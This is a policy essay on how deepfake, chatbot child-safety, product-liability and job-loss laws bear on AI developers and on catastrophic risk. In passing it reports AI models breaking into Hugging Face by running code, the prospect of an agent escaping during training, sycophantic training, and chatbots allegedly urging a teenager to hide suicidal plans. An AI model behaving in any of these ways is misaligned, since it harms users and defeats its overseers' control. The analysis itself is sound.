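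The process may be faster for AI. Facebook opened to the general public in 2006 and first lost a jury trial over addictive design in 2026. Jennifer King, a privacy researcher at Stanford, told Bansal and Hendrix that AI developers are now "on notice" that they won't have five to seven years to work out how to treat children and teenagers. Lawyers have tested arguments about defective design, and legislators can adapt bills they have already written.

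The comparison is less helpful for catastrophic risk because social media harms people while they use it. If a teenager is injured by her feed, a lawsuit can address the feed itself, and the company can change it afterwards. Loss of control over a frontier model could begin before release, when there are no customers to sue. If the result were a catastrophe, damages awarded afterwards would be of little use.

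The prospect of a huge penalty can still influence a company. Meta gave up features it had defended for years when it faced a possible $1.4 trillion penalty. An AI developer that expected liability on that scale for a lost model might spend more to prevent the loss. The size of the penalty would depend largely on how courts counted violations. New Mexico's $25 billion penalty is about $580 for each of 43 million violations, less than a quarter of the $2,500 per violation that California is seeking from each defendant in its OpenAI case. The difference in the totals comes almost entirely from the number of violations. But even a huge penalty deters a company only if the company expects to be caught and to still exist when the court rules.

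Meta's auditor is a more promising precedent. A court that can give an outsider access to a social media company's internal systems could plausibly do the same at an AI developer, including access to unreleased models. The First Amendment might also be less of an obstacle to AI rules than to rules about feeds, which restrict what people see. For example, a requirement to isolate a model during training restricts what a company does with its computers. Requirements to publish risk assessments could be more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, given what happened to California's design code.

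The settlement also handles competition in an unusual way. If TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept equivalent obligations, Meta's default daily limit for teenagers falls from two hours to one and its payments rise. This reduces the disadvantage of being the only company to restrict itself. But a new app could undo the condition if it had at least five million teenage users who spent at least 30 minutes a day on it for four months in a row. A similar clause could make AI developers more willing to slow down, but an AI agreement would need to cover newcomers, including foreign ones, before they became a threat.

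AI's opponents can try to block the large new data centres that frontier developers keep needing, because local officials can refuse to approve them. Social media's critics didn't really have this option. Social media also runs in data centres, but stopping one would not have made Instagram less addictive, and few people tried.

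## Deepfake and intimate-image laws

Deepfakes were the most common subject in MultiState's count of state AI laws for 2025. Congress has not passed a general AI law, but it passed a law on fake nudes the same year. Most of these laws are output regulation, meaning they govern what an AI system produces or how people use it, rather than how companies build capable models.

### How the TAKE IT DOWN Act works

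President Trump signed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 19 May 2025. It made publishing intimate images of someone without their consent a federal crime and gave online platforms a year to set up a process for removing them.

Suppose a man makes a fake nude of a colleague and posts it. National Law Review's *The Take It Down Act Takes Effect* (2026) sets out what a prosecutor would have to prove:

- He published the image knowingly and without her consent.
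- She is identifiable, and a reasonable viewer couldn't tell the image from a real one.
- The image doesn't concern a public matter or show something she had chosen to expose in public or commercially.
- Publishing it harmed her, or he meant it to.

For a real photograph, the prosecutor must show that the person pictured had a reasonable expectation of privacy, rather than that they did not consent to publication. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. Threatening to publish is also a crime, but making a fake of an adult and keeping it is not.

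The colleague can also ask the platform to remove the image. According to National Law Review's *FTC Begins Enforcement of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026), her written request must include a signature, enough information to find the image, a statement that she believes in good faith that it is nonconsensual, and her contact details. The platform then has 48 hours to take the image down and make reasonable efforts to remove known copies. If it doesn't, she can complain to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, which can seek up to $53,088 per violation. The Act doesn't let her sue the platform or the man.

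Lawyers still disagree about when the 48 hours begin. Mondaq's *TAKE IT DOWN Compliance* explains that a request might be valid as soon as it contains the required information, or only if the image really is nonconsensual. The Act protects platforms that remove lawful material in good faith, so a cautious platform will remove an image before checking whether the complaint is true. That helps victims, but it also lets someone use a false complaint to get a lawful picture removed.

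### Enforcement so far

Prosecutors have used the Act's criminal provisions. Cole (2026), in *First ‘Take It Down Act’ Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*, reports that James Strahler received 15 years in prison for crimes that involved real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence against numerous victims. The Act's maximum prison terms are much lower, so most of his sentence presumably reflects other offences. In June 2026 the Justice Department also seized the web addresses of sites that had published fake nudes of famous women, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026).

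The FTC (2026) began enforcing the removal duty on 19 May, a week after its chairman sent warning letters to 15 large companies, including Meta, TikTok and X. It also warned 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. In September the agency was still inviting victims to report platforms (FTC, *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images*, 2026), and it doesn't appear to have brought a case against one since.

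The FTC's letters to the nudify companies show how little the Act regulates technology. The FTC objected that the companies had no process for victims to request removal, not that they sold a tool for making fake nudes. A company could apparently fix that problem by adding a complaint form. In the letters, the FTC also mentions its older power over unfair practices, which might cover the tool itself, but it does not formally find that anyone has broken the law.

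### Lawsuits, state laws and labels

The DEFIANCE Act would give victims a right to sue, which the TAKE IT DOWN Act does not. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), the subject of a sexual deepfake could sue anyone who knowingly made it, shared it, or requested and received it without consent. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected with assault, stalking or harassment. The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 13 January 2026, but the House hadn't voted by late November, and the bill will lapse unless the House votes before this Congress ends. Laurel Lee, a Republican supporter of the bill, told reporters that it is "not a cause of action against a tech company", according to Roll Call's *Paris Hilton joins House advocates behind deepfakes bill* (2026). That probably made the bill easier to pass in the Senate, and it means no AI developer would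 have to change anything.

States have gone further and lost more often in court. Almost every state has criminal rules on deepfakes, according to IAPP's *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). Laws on sexual images have a fairly strong legal basis, since the supreme courts of Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota have upheld laws against publishing real ones. Laws on election deepfakes have a weaker basis because they restrict political speech, which the First Amendment protects most strongly. California passed two in 2024, and a satirist who had parodied a Kamala Harris advertisement challenged them. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down both. He found that Section 230 overrode the law requiring platforms to remove deceptive election content, and that the law aimed at people who distribute such content violated the First Amendment.

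A Minnesota law forbids website operators and software developers from letting people nudify pictures of identifiable people, with civil penalties of up to $500,000. State Senator Erin Maye Quade began work on it after a group of women told her that a man they knew had turned their social media photos into realistic sexual images, according to CBS News' *Request by Elon Musk's xAI to temporarily halt Minnesota nudification technology ban*. Musk's AI company, xAI, sued a few days before the law took effect on 1 August 2026, arguing that the law also bans consensual images and images that are never shared. Masnick (2026), in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit*, agrees that the law is far too broad, although he thinks people should shun the apps and those who use them.

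A district judge twice refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. But on 2 October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked it, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). These early rulings don't settle whether a state can ban such a tool. That question matters well beyond Minnesota because few other American image laws bind developers.

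The Fox News poll showed that voters strongly favour labels. In the European Union, AI providers must put machine-readable marks on generated content, and those who use AI to make deepfakes must disclose it. Both duties began on 2 August 2026, though systems already on sale had until 2 December to add the marks, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A label can stop people from being fooled by a fake speech, but it does little for the subject of a fake nude, who may be humiliated even if every viewer knows the picture is fake.

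The United Kingdom has used criminal law against both the people who make images and the tools they use. Creating or requesting intimate deepfakes became an offence in early 2026; sharing them was already illegal. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, included an offence of possessing, making or supplying AI tools designed to produce child sexual abuse images. In January 2026 ministers said they would also use the bill to ban nudification tools.

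### The Grok images

The January announcement was a response to a scandal at X, Musk's social network. In late December 2025, xAI gave its chatbot, Grok, a feature for editing pictures on X. Users asked it to undress women and girls, and Grok posted the results publicly, often in reply to the victim's own photo. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

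Regulators had to use laws written for other purposes. *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain* (Seck and Maier, 2026) describes investigations of X under the Digital Services Act and the GDPR, Europe's data protection law. The Digital Services Act requires large platforms to assess the risks of a feature before launching it, and the GDPR applies because a photo of a recognisable person is personal data. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X under the Online Safety Act, but it couldn't investigate images made in the separate Grok app because the Act doesn't cover every chatbot. California's attorney general demanded that xAI stop, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok.

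The TAKE IT DOWN Act was of limited use. Its requirement to remove images within 48 hours would not take effect for another four months. Its criminal offence requires that someone knowingly publish an image, so it is hard to apply when a user requests the picture and a chatbot posts it.

On 9 January xAI limited image generation on X to paying users, which reduced the number of images. About a week later it announced blocks on image edits that put real people in revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok afterwards still obtained sexualised images of people after telling it that those people did not consent. In its Minnesota lawsuit, xAI maintains that it strictly prohibits such images and has sued users who evaded its blocks, according to FOX 9's *Minnesota's AI nudification ban remains in effect after legal challenge from xAI* (2026). All the changes xAI announced restricted how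 people could use the feature, and it did not announce that it had retrained the model.

The scandal had a much greater effect on legislation. The Senate passed the DEFIANCE Act within about two weeks of the first reports. By early February, Spain, France, Ireland and Slovenia were among the countries that wanted a ban in the EU's AI Act, according to *Momentum builds for EU AI Act to ban sexualized deep fakes* (Bertuzzi, 2026). The ban began to apply less than a year after Grok's feature launched, which is very fast for European law. The EU was already amending the AI Act for other reasons, so supporters of a ban didn't have to start a new bill. The scandal also had visible victims, unlike the Hugging Face intrusion.

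### What these laws would change at the frontier

The five questions for judging whether a law touches the drivers of catastrophe give fairly similar answers for most of these laws.

| Law | Whom it binds | Trigger | Where it acts | Maximum sanction | Frontier model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act, offence | People who publish images | Publication or a threat | Output | Two years in prison, three for images of minors | No |
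| TAKE IT DOWN Act, removal | Platforms | A victim's valid request | Output and harm | $53,088 per violation | No |
| DEFIANCE Act (not passed) | People who make, share or seek images | A victim's lawsuit | Harm | $250,000, plus any punitive damages | No |
| California election laws (struck down) | People who post and large platforms | Deceptive election content | Output | Court orders and damages | No |
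| Minnesota's ban (temporarily blocked) | Operators and developers of tools | A tool nudifies a picture | Use and output | $500,000 civil penalty | Probably only its filters |
| UK offences | Users, and suppliers of abusive tools | Making an image or supplying a tool | Release and use | Prison | No, unless designed for abuse |
| EU labelling rules | Providers and deployers | Releasing a system or showing a deepfake | Release and output | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Only the marks on its output |
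| EU ban | Providers and deployers | Release without safeguards, or deliberate use | Release and use | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Possibly its training data and refusals |

Most of these laws don't affect training runs because a company can comply more cheaply after training, by removing an image, filtering requests or withdrawing image editing from its product. The computing for a frontier training run costs roughly $500 million. A platform would need about 9,400 violations at the FTC's maximum penalty to owe that much, and it could avoid them all by acting on the complaints it receives.

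These laws also don't cover the abilities that matter most for catastrophe. The models that broke into Hugging Face did so by writing and running code. OpenAI could have obeyed every law in the table and the intrusion would still have happened the same way.

### Europe's duty to build in safeguards

The main exception is the EU ban, which has applied since 2 December 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the ban's scope in its recitals, the introductory paragraphs that guide how courts read a law. Providers may not put a system on the market if it is intended to make nonconsensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban also covers a general system if such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. People and businesses that use a system break the ban only if they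 deliberately use it to make such material.

This second kind of case is the important one because it covers ordinary image generators that were not designed for abuse. The recitals' examples of safeguards include removing material from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and outputs, and detecting abuse. Safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce the chance of it. A provider must also correct failures that it observes or that others report.

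The ban can therefore influence training without requiring any particular change to it. A developer with good enough output filters could leave its training data unchanged. The recitals also state that the prohibition should not prevent providers from developing the technical capability to generate images, so the law limits which systems a company may release but not how capable they can become.

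Older laws against possessing child sexual abuse images do bind developers during training. They exist almost everywhere and have no general exception for AI. In 2023 Stanford researchers found more than 1,000 verified examples among the images linked in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train image generators. The organisation behind the dataset withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. This may be the clearest case of an image law changing what goes into a model, but removing a thousand pictures from billions doesn't make the model noticeably less capable.

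It is still uncertain how well the ban will work in practice. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). National authorities and the EU's AI Office will share enforcement, and victims can also go to court themselves. But a victim must be identifiable, and women's rights advocate Belén Luna Sanz told Tech Policy Press that this sets a considerably higher threshold for protecting victims (*EU Lawmakers Move to Ban AI Nudifiers But Enforcement Remains Unclear*).

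### Could the same duty cover weapons and hacking?

A legislature could easily copy the wording to forbid the release of any model for which help with a biological weapon was a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, unless the developer had adequate safeguards. Several of the same techniques would apply, including filtering the training data. Separate EU rules already require providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address risks that include biological incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control.

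It is difficult to decide what counts as adequate. An inspector can test an image generator by uploading a photo of a consenting colleague and asking for a nude, but nobody can safely test whether a model's instructions would produce a working pathogen, so the evidence has to come from harmless substitutes. Dangerous requests are also harder to recognise. A fake nude is usually obvious from the picture, even if consent isn't, but a question about growing a virus could come from a vaccine researcher. Code that finds a weakness in a hospital's network is useful to the hospital's security staff as well as to an attacker.

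A standard of "sufficiently reduce" also works better for harms that accumulate case by case. If a safeguard had stopped 99% of Grok's estimated three million images, the remaining 30,000 would still have seriously harmed the people in them, but the total harm would have been far smaller. With a pathogen, the 1% that got through could include the one request that led to an attack, particularly if the attacker could keep rewording it. A law on biological misuse would need a much stricter standard, and developers could reasonably argue that no available safeguard would meet it.

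Even a strict version would cover only misuse of released models. It wouldn't apply to a model that a company used only internally, to stolen weights or to an agent that escaped during training.

Safeguard duties are even less effective for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A filter on a company's website doesn't protect a downloaded copy, and a user can often undo refusal training with a modest amount of further training. Data cleaning lasts longer because the model never learned the removed material, but someone with suitable images can still teach it. The EU recitals partly reflect these limits. Under them, safeguards should withstand foreseeable evasion "without significant technical modification", and regulators may take open-source release into account when judging how a provider should correct failures.

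AlgorithmWatch's *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that providers who take appropriate precautions should not be liable when others misuse their systems. That is reasonable for images, because holding every open-source developer responsible for every altered copy could end open release while other tools continued to cause the same harm. For biological weapons, a law with the same exemption would miss the people most likely to do damage, since someone planning mass murder will not be deterred by having to modify a model. A legislature that took that risk seriously might have to regulate whether model weights can be released at all.

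### Whether these laws reduce abuse

People campaigned for these laws to reduce sexual abuse, not to make frontier models safer, so the laws should also be judged on whether they reduce abuse. There is little evidence on this so far. The American removal duty is about six months old, the EU ban has only just begun, and no published study seems to have compared the amount of abuse before and after either took effect.

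One experiment gives some reason to expect the removal duty to work. In *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, Li Qiwei and colleagues (2024) posted 50 AI-generated nudes on X and reported half as copyright violations and half under X's policy against nonconsensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within about a day and none of the others within three weeks. Federal law backed the copyright complaints but did not yet back the nudity policy. The sample was small and came from one platform, but the difference is large enough to suggest that a legal duty can get images removed.

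Removal also depends on the victim finding the image. Legal 500's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) notes that it is hard to know a deepfake exists, especially when people share it privately. A victim may also have to complain to one platform after another as copies spread. The FTC's chairman has asked large platforms to consider using and sharing hashes, digital fingerprints that let a service recognise an image it has already removed. *May 19 Deadline for TAKE IT DOWN Act Compliance* presents this as a request rather than as part of the duty.

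The scale of the problem is a reason to act on the tools as well. Legal 500 reports that people had downloaded nudify apps 483 million times by April 2026, and cites a UNICEF figure of 1.2 million children who were the subject of sexual deepfakes in 2025. These figures predate the removal duty and the EU ban, so they can't show whether the laws work, but they do show why the European Commission considers removal inadequate. *Regulamentul UE privind inteligența artificială interzice aplicațiile de „nudificare” neconsensuală* quotes the Commission's vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, as arguing that taking content down after the harm is done isn't nearly enough. On the day the ban began, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudify apps off their services. Their answers may matter more to victims than any change to a model, because people often find these apps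 through app stores.

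## Chatbot and child-safety laws

Most deepfake laws punish a person who misused a tool. Parents who sue over chatbots blame the company that made the tool, so their complaint bears more directly on how developers build and test models. Their stories have also raised public interest in AI regulation, which warnings about extinction did not. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that internet searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through years of expert warnings and rose only in late August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to chatbots.

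### The lawsuits

In 2024, the mother of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who died after becoming attached to a chatbot that played a Game of Thrones character, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google. The suit alleges that the chatbot drew him into a sexual relationship and dismissed his allusions to suicide, according to The Western Journal's *Congress Moves to Protect Children from the Dangers of AI Chatbots*. A federal judge allowed the main claims to proceed in May 2025. Mondaq's *AI Litigation Roundup* reports that Character.AI and Google have settled multiple suits since January 2026. The Setzer family's was among them, so no jury decided whether the chatbot caused his death. Character.AI declared bankruptcy in October 2026. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*, mentions significant revenue struggles as well as the lawsuits.

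Adam Raine started using ChatGPT for schoolwork about seven months before he died in April 2025. In Raine v. OpenAI, his parents allege that ChatGPT gave him detailed information about suicide and urged him to hide his plans from his family. Their complaint, as cited by Orlins in *ChatGPT Mentioned Suicide to a Teenager 1,275 Times*, also alleges that OpenAI's monitoring software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that the conversations continued. If these figures are right, the software detected the danger, but OpenAI had not set it up to intervene.

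OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the teenager's death. It blames his "misuse" of the product and says its terms forbid asking for advice on suicide. It also says he told ChatGPT that his suicidal thoughts had begun at age 11, years before he used it (Thubron, in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*), and that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources more than 100 times. Both sides accept that he discussed suicide with the chatbot. The full logs are not public, so outsiders can't judge whose excerpts are more representative.

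In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) brought 12 suits against OpenAI, including Raine, into one proceeding. By 1 December there were 33, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). Some involve adults, and some are about delusions rather than suicide. None appears to have reached a verdict.

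State governments have also sued OpenAI, with Florida filing in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe when they were harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of testing models too little before release and of building dependence through sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The same complaints cite the Hugging Face intrusion, and Iowa brings a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents. Iowa's count comes closest to addressing a driver of catastrophe, but no court has ruled on it yet.

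### The rules that followed

California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots capable of meeting a user's social needs over repeated conversations. The operator must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a protocol for referring users who express suicidal thoughts to crisis services. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must also take reasonable steps to prevent sexually explicit content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Anyone harmed by a violation can sue for an injunction and for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

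SB 243's definition could include general assistants as well as apps sold as companions. A suit filed in November 2026 may test this. In the suit, which includes a claim under SB 243, parents allege that Google's Gemini helped their 13-year-old daughter plan a suicide she did not attempt, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*.

New York's first companion-chatbot law, in force since November 2025, requires similar disclosures and a crisis protocol for users of all ages. The attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day. In June 2026 legislators passed a stricter bill, S 9051, which bars companion chatbots for users under 18 and allows fines of up to $25,000 per violation, according to Tech Times' *New York Bans AI Companion Chatbots for Kids* (2026). The law against chatbots flattering children that Governor Hochul signed in October is probably S 9051.

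The federal GUARD Act would also keep minors away from AI companions. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, and several parents of children who had died or harmed themselves attended. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee first narrowed the bill to require age checks only for companion chatbots. Biometric Update's *US lawmakers move to restrict AI chatbots used by kids* describes age checks for every chatbot user, which may reflect the earlier text. Companies whose products engage children in sexually explicit conversations or push them towards self-harm would face criminal fines of up to $250,000 per offence. Some supporters worry about companies collecting so many identity documents. The full Senate doesn't appear to have voted on the bill.

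The FTC began its inquiry in September 2025 by ordering seven companies to explain how they measure, test and monitor the harms of their chatbots. It issued the orders under its power to study an industry. The companies must answer, but the orders are not accusations and don't require them to change their products.

China's rules on human-like AI interaction have applied since 15 July 2026. Its internet regulator published a draft in December 2025 that went further than the American laws, though the final rules may differ in detail. The draft required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours, have a person take over when someone expressed an intention to die, and obtain a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. It barred them from making addiction or the replacement of human contact a design goal. It also required them to make models safer during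 training, for example by using prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Under the draft, a service would have to pass a security assessment at launch and when it reached a million registered users, and regulators could order a provider to correct problems or suspend the service.

| Rule | Whom it binds | Trigger | Where it acts | Sanction | Frontier model changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
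| California's SB 243 | Operators | Offering a companion chatbot, with more duties for known minors | Use and output | Private lawsuits, at least $1,000 per violation | Unlikely |
| New York's 2025 law | Operators | Offering a companion chatbot | Use and output | $15,000 a day | Unlikely |
| New York's S 9051 | Operators | A user under 18 | Use and output | $25,000 per violation | Possibly, to reduce flattery |
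| GUARD Act (not passed) | Providers | A minor's access, or harmful content | Use and output | $250,000 per offence | Possibly its refusals |
| FTC inquiry | Seven companies | An order to answer | None | Court enforcement of the order | No |
| China's rules, as drafted | Providers | Launch, number of users, signs of distress | Training, release and use | Correction or suspension | Yes, but not how capable it is |

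### Which duties reach the model

As with the deepfake laws, a company can meet most of these duties without retraining a model. It can put the disclosure in the app, check ages before a conversation starts, and use separate software to detect talk of suicide.

A ban on flattery is harder to meet this way because sycophancy comes partly from training. Developers adjust models using people's ratings, and people tend to rate agreement highly. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model that had become too flattering, and later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A company could instruct its chatbot not to flatter children, but the instruction might lose its effect over hours of conversation. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that parts of a model's safety training can degrade in long exchanges.

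Banning minors gives a company less reason to change its model, because it can comply by keeping children out. At $25,000 each, violations involving 20,000 children would cost $500 million, about as much as the computing for a frontier training run. Even a large developer would take that seriously, but it would probably respond by adding age checks. A rule that lets teenagers use a chatbot only if it behaves well gives the company more reason to improve its training, but it also exposes teenagers to harm if the training fails.

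### What developers changed

In November 2025, Character.AI stopped letting users under 18 have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. OpenAI introduced parental controls and, Thubron reports, stopped ChatGPT from discussing suicide with under-18s.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that it had also updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts, and that responses falling short of its standards had dropped by 65 to 80%. It promised to add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for future models. These figures are the company's own, and the lawsuits may not have been its only reason for the changes. Still, the changes show that a grievance about child safety can affect how a company trains and tests its models before release.

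The changes are only loosely connected to catastrophic risk. Developers also use refusal training and monitoring software against requests for help with weapons, so better versions could reduce misuse. Sycophancy is a mild form of misalignment, since the model learns to please people rather than help them as its developers intended. Research on reducing it may be useful for more serious cases. But a model that handles a suicidal teenager well can be just as good at hacking, and better safeguards in ChatGPT would not have stopped the internal research model behind the Hugging Face intrusion.

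### Product liability

Product liability could influence developers more than any of the American chatbot laws, because it lets a plaintiff challenge how a company designed and tested its product. The plaintiff generally has to show four things:

1. The chatbot is a product, if the claim is for strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness.
2. It had a defective design, or the company failed to warn of a risk it knew or should have known about.
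3. The defect was a substantial cause of the harm.
4. Someone suffered an actual injury.

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict liability. The judge in the Setzer case took a middle position, treating the Character.AI app as a product where a claim arose from its design "rather than ideas or expressions within the app", according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. That distinction works for a missing age check. It is harder to apply to an alleged defect such as the chatbot's tendency to agree with a suicidal user, which comes from the design but causes harm through words. Her ruling came early in the case and does not bind California's courts.

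Causation may be harder to prove. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and wrongful death claims will depend on causation and the facts of each case. Suicide usually has several causes, and people may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger. OpenAI has estimated that more than a million people a week send ChatGPT messages with explicit signs of suicidal planning. The estimate shows how important good responses are, but it doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT has made worse.

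Negligence law could create a duty to test before release, whether or not ChatGPT is a product, because negligence depends on what a reasonably careful developer would have done. The Raines allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing of GPT-4o into a week to launch ahead of Google. The parents suing over Gemini similarly allege that Google rushed out a model it knew was dangerous in order to gain ground on competitors. If juries repeatedly found such testing inadequate, releasing a model early would become more expensive for every developer, which would weaken the competitive pressure to rush.

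Plaintiffs can influence developers without winning at trial. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) points out that even a company that wins may have to hand over records of its design decisions, internal testing and risk assessments. A developer that expects a court to read those records has reason to test properly, but also some reason to avoid writing down what it finds.

Testing prompted by a lawsuit would probably focus on the kind of injury at issue in the case. In a federal suit against OpenAI, the judge wrote that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks a company knew about, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*). A verdict about suicide would therefore give a developer little reason to test whether a model could escape its test environment.

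Lawsuits over violence are closer to catastrophic misuse. Victims and families have sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman. OpenAI replied that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). If the courts reject that defence, developers will have more reason to restrict information that could help someone plan an attack, including a much larger one.

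None of this helps until someone has been harmed. A parent can't recover damages because a model might help a stranger release a pathogen, and courts generally won't hear a private claim over a risk that everyone shares equally. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old who died in Lebanon, want OpenAI to restrict children's access to ChatGPT until an independent party verifies its safety (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). That restriction would protect other children, but the family can ask for it only because their son died.

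State attorneys general can sue in more cases, because consumer protection laws often let them act against a misleading claim even if no customer was injured. A state could in principle sue a developer that exaggerated its safeguards against biological weapons. Those laws would be much harder to use against a developer that had neither released a dangerous model nor made claims about it.

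## Job-loss policies

A parent who sues over a chatbot can point to a specific child and product. People who blame AI for a shortage of jobs usually have nothing comparable, because an employer that never advertises a post hasn't injured anyone in particular. This makes their complaint hard to take to court and hard to measure.

### What AI has done to employment so far

The most detailed American evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month. Total employment at the firms in the sample rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It rose by about 4% in the fifth of jobs most exposed to AI, meaning those with the most tasks that a language model could do or speed up. The sample contains only firms that stayed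 in business throughout, which probably raises both figures. Still, there is no sign of general job loss, and several other studies cited in the paper also found none.

Young workers have done worse. Among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the jobs more exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the less exposed ones. Employment in the more exposed jobs is now 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, up from 15% a year earlier. The gap comes mostly from reduced hiring, not layoffs, and employers cut back mainly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks rather than to help with them. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

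Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused the gap. The gap shrinks when they account for education, some of it appeared before ChatGPT, and national surveys show a smaller gap. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which weakens the rival explanation that higher rates caused it. According to a policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, other researchers have found similar effects on young workers in the United States and Britain.

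Most Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, but the data end in June 2026 and can't show whether they are right. The evidence for complaints about job loss is strongest for young adults, whose concern about AI has grown fastest.

### Disclosure of AI layoffs

Several bills would at least track the jobs lost to AI. In November 2025, senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. CIO Dive reports that the bill would require public companies and federal agencies to tell the Labor Department every quarter how many people they had laid off largely because of AI. They would also have to report positions they had left unfilled because of AI, according to MeriTalk. The figures on unfilled positions would be more useful, because most of the change for young workers has come through hiring. Both sets of figures would be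 hard to check, because an employer can blame AI for cuts it would have made anyway, or keep quiet about AI to avoid bad publicity.

A milder bill, the Workforce Transparency Act, would let companies contribute data voluntarily. FedScoop's *Senators seek Labor-led database on AI workforce impacts* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the bill's supporters.

California already requires employers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff at sites with at least 75 staff. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* describes a mass layoff as one affecting 50 or more people within 30 days. From 1 January 2027, a state law, SB 951, requires employers to state at the top of the notice if automation was a substantial cause. They must also list the job functions they are automating and the type of technology. A company that only stops recruiting graduates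 does not have to give notice.

### Limits on automated management

California's No Robo Bosses Act, SB 947, addresses the fear of being managed by software more than the fear of being replaced by it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. Employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If they rely "primarily" on one, a person must corroborate the decision from the underlying data or other evidence, and the employer must tell the worker about the system. National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out that the law doesn't define "primarily relies", so courts will probably have to.

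Suppose software flags an employee as chronically absent. If a reviewer checks the file and finds that she was on protected leave, the employer can't use the software's finding against her. This protects workers against careless automation, but an employer can comply fully and still replace her whole department with AI, as long as a person makes the decision.

Newsom had vetoed a broader version in 2025. According to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, that bill would also have covered hiring, promotion and independent contractors. Another new California law bars employers from using AI surveillance to infer workers' emotions.

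### Retraining and transition funds

The U.S. Senate's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Warner introduced in July, would pay for retraining and related support to help workers move to new jobs. It gives priority to several groups, including recent graduates and entry-level workers who face declining hiring, and nobody would have to prove that they had lost a job because of AI. Employers could get grants if they agreed to targets for keeping or redeploying staff and to procedures for consulting them.

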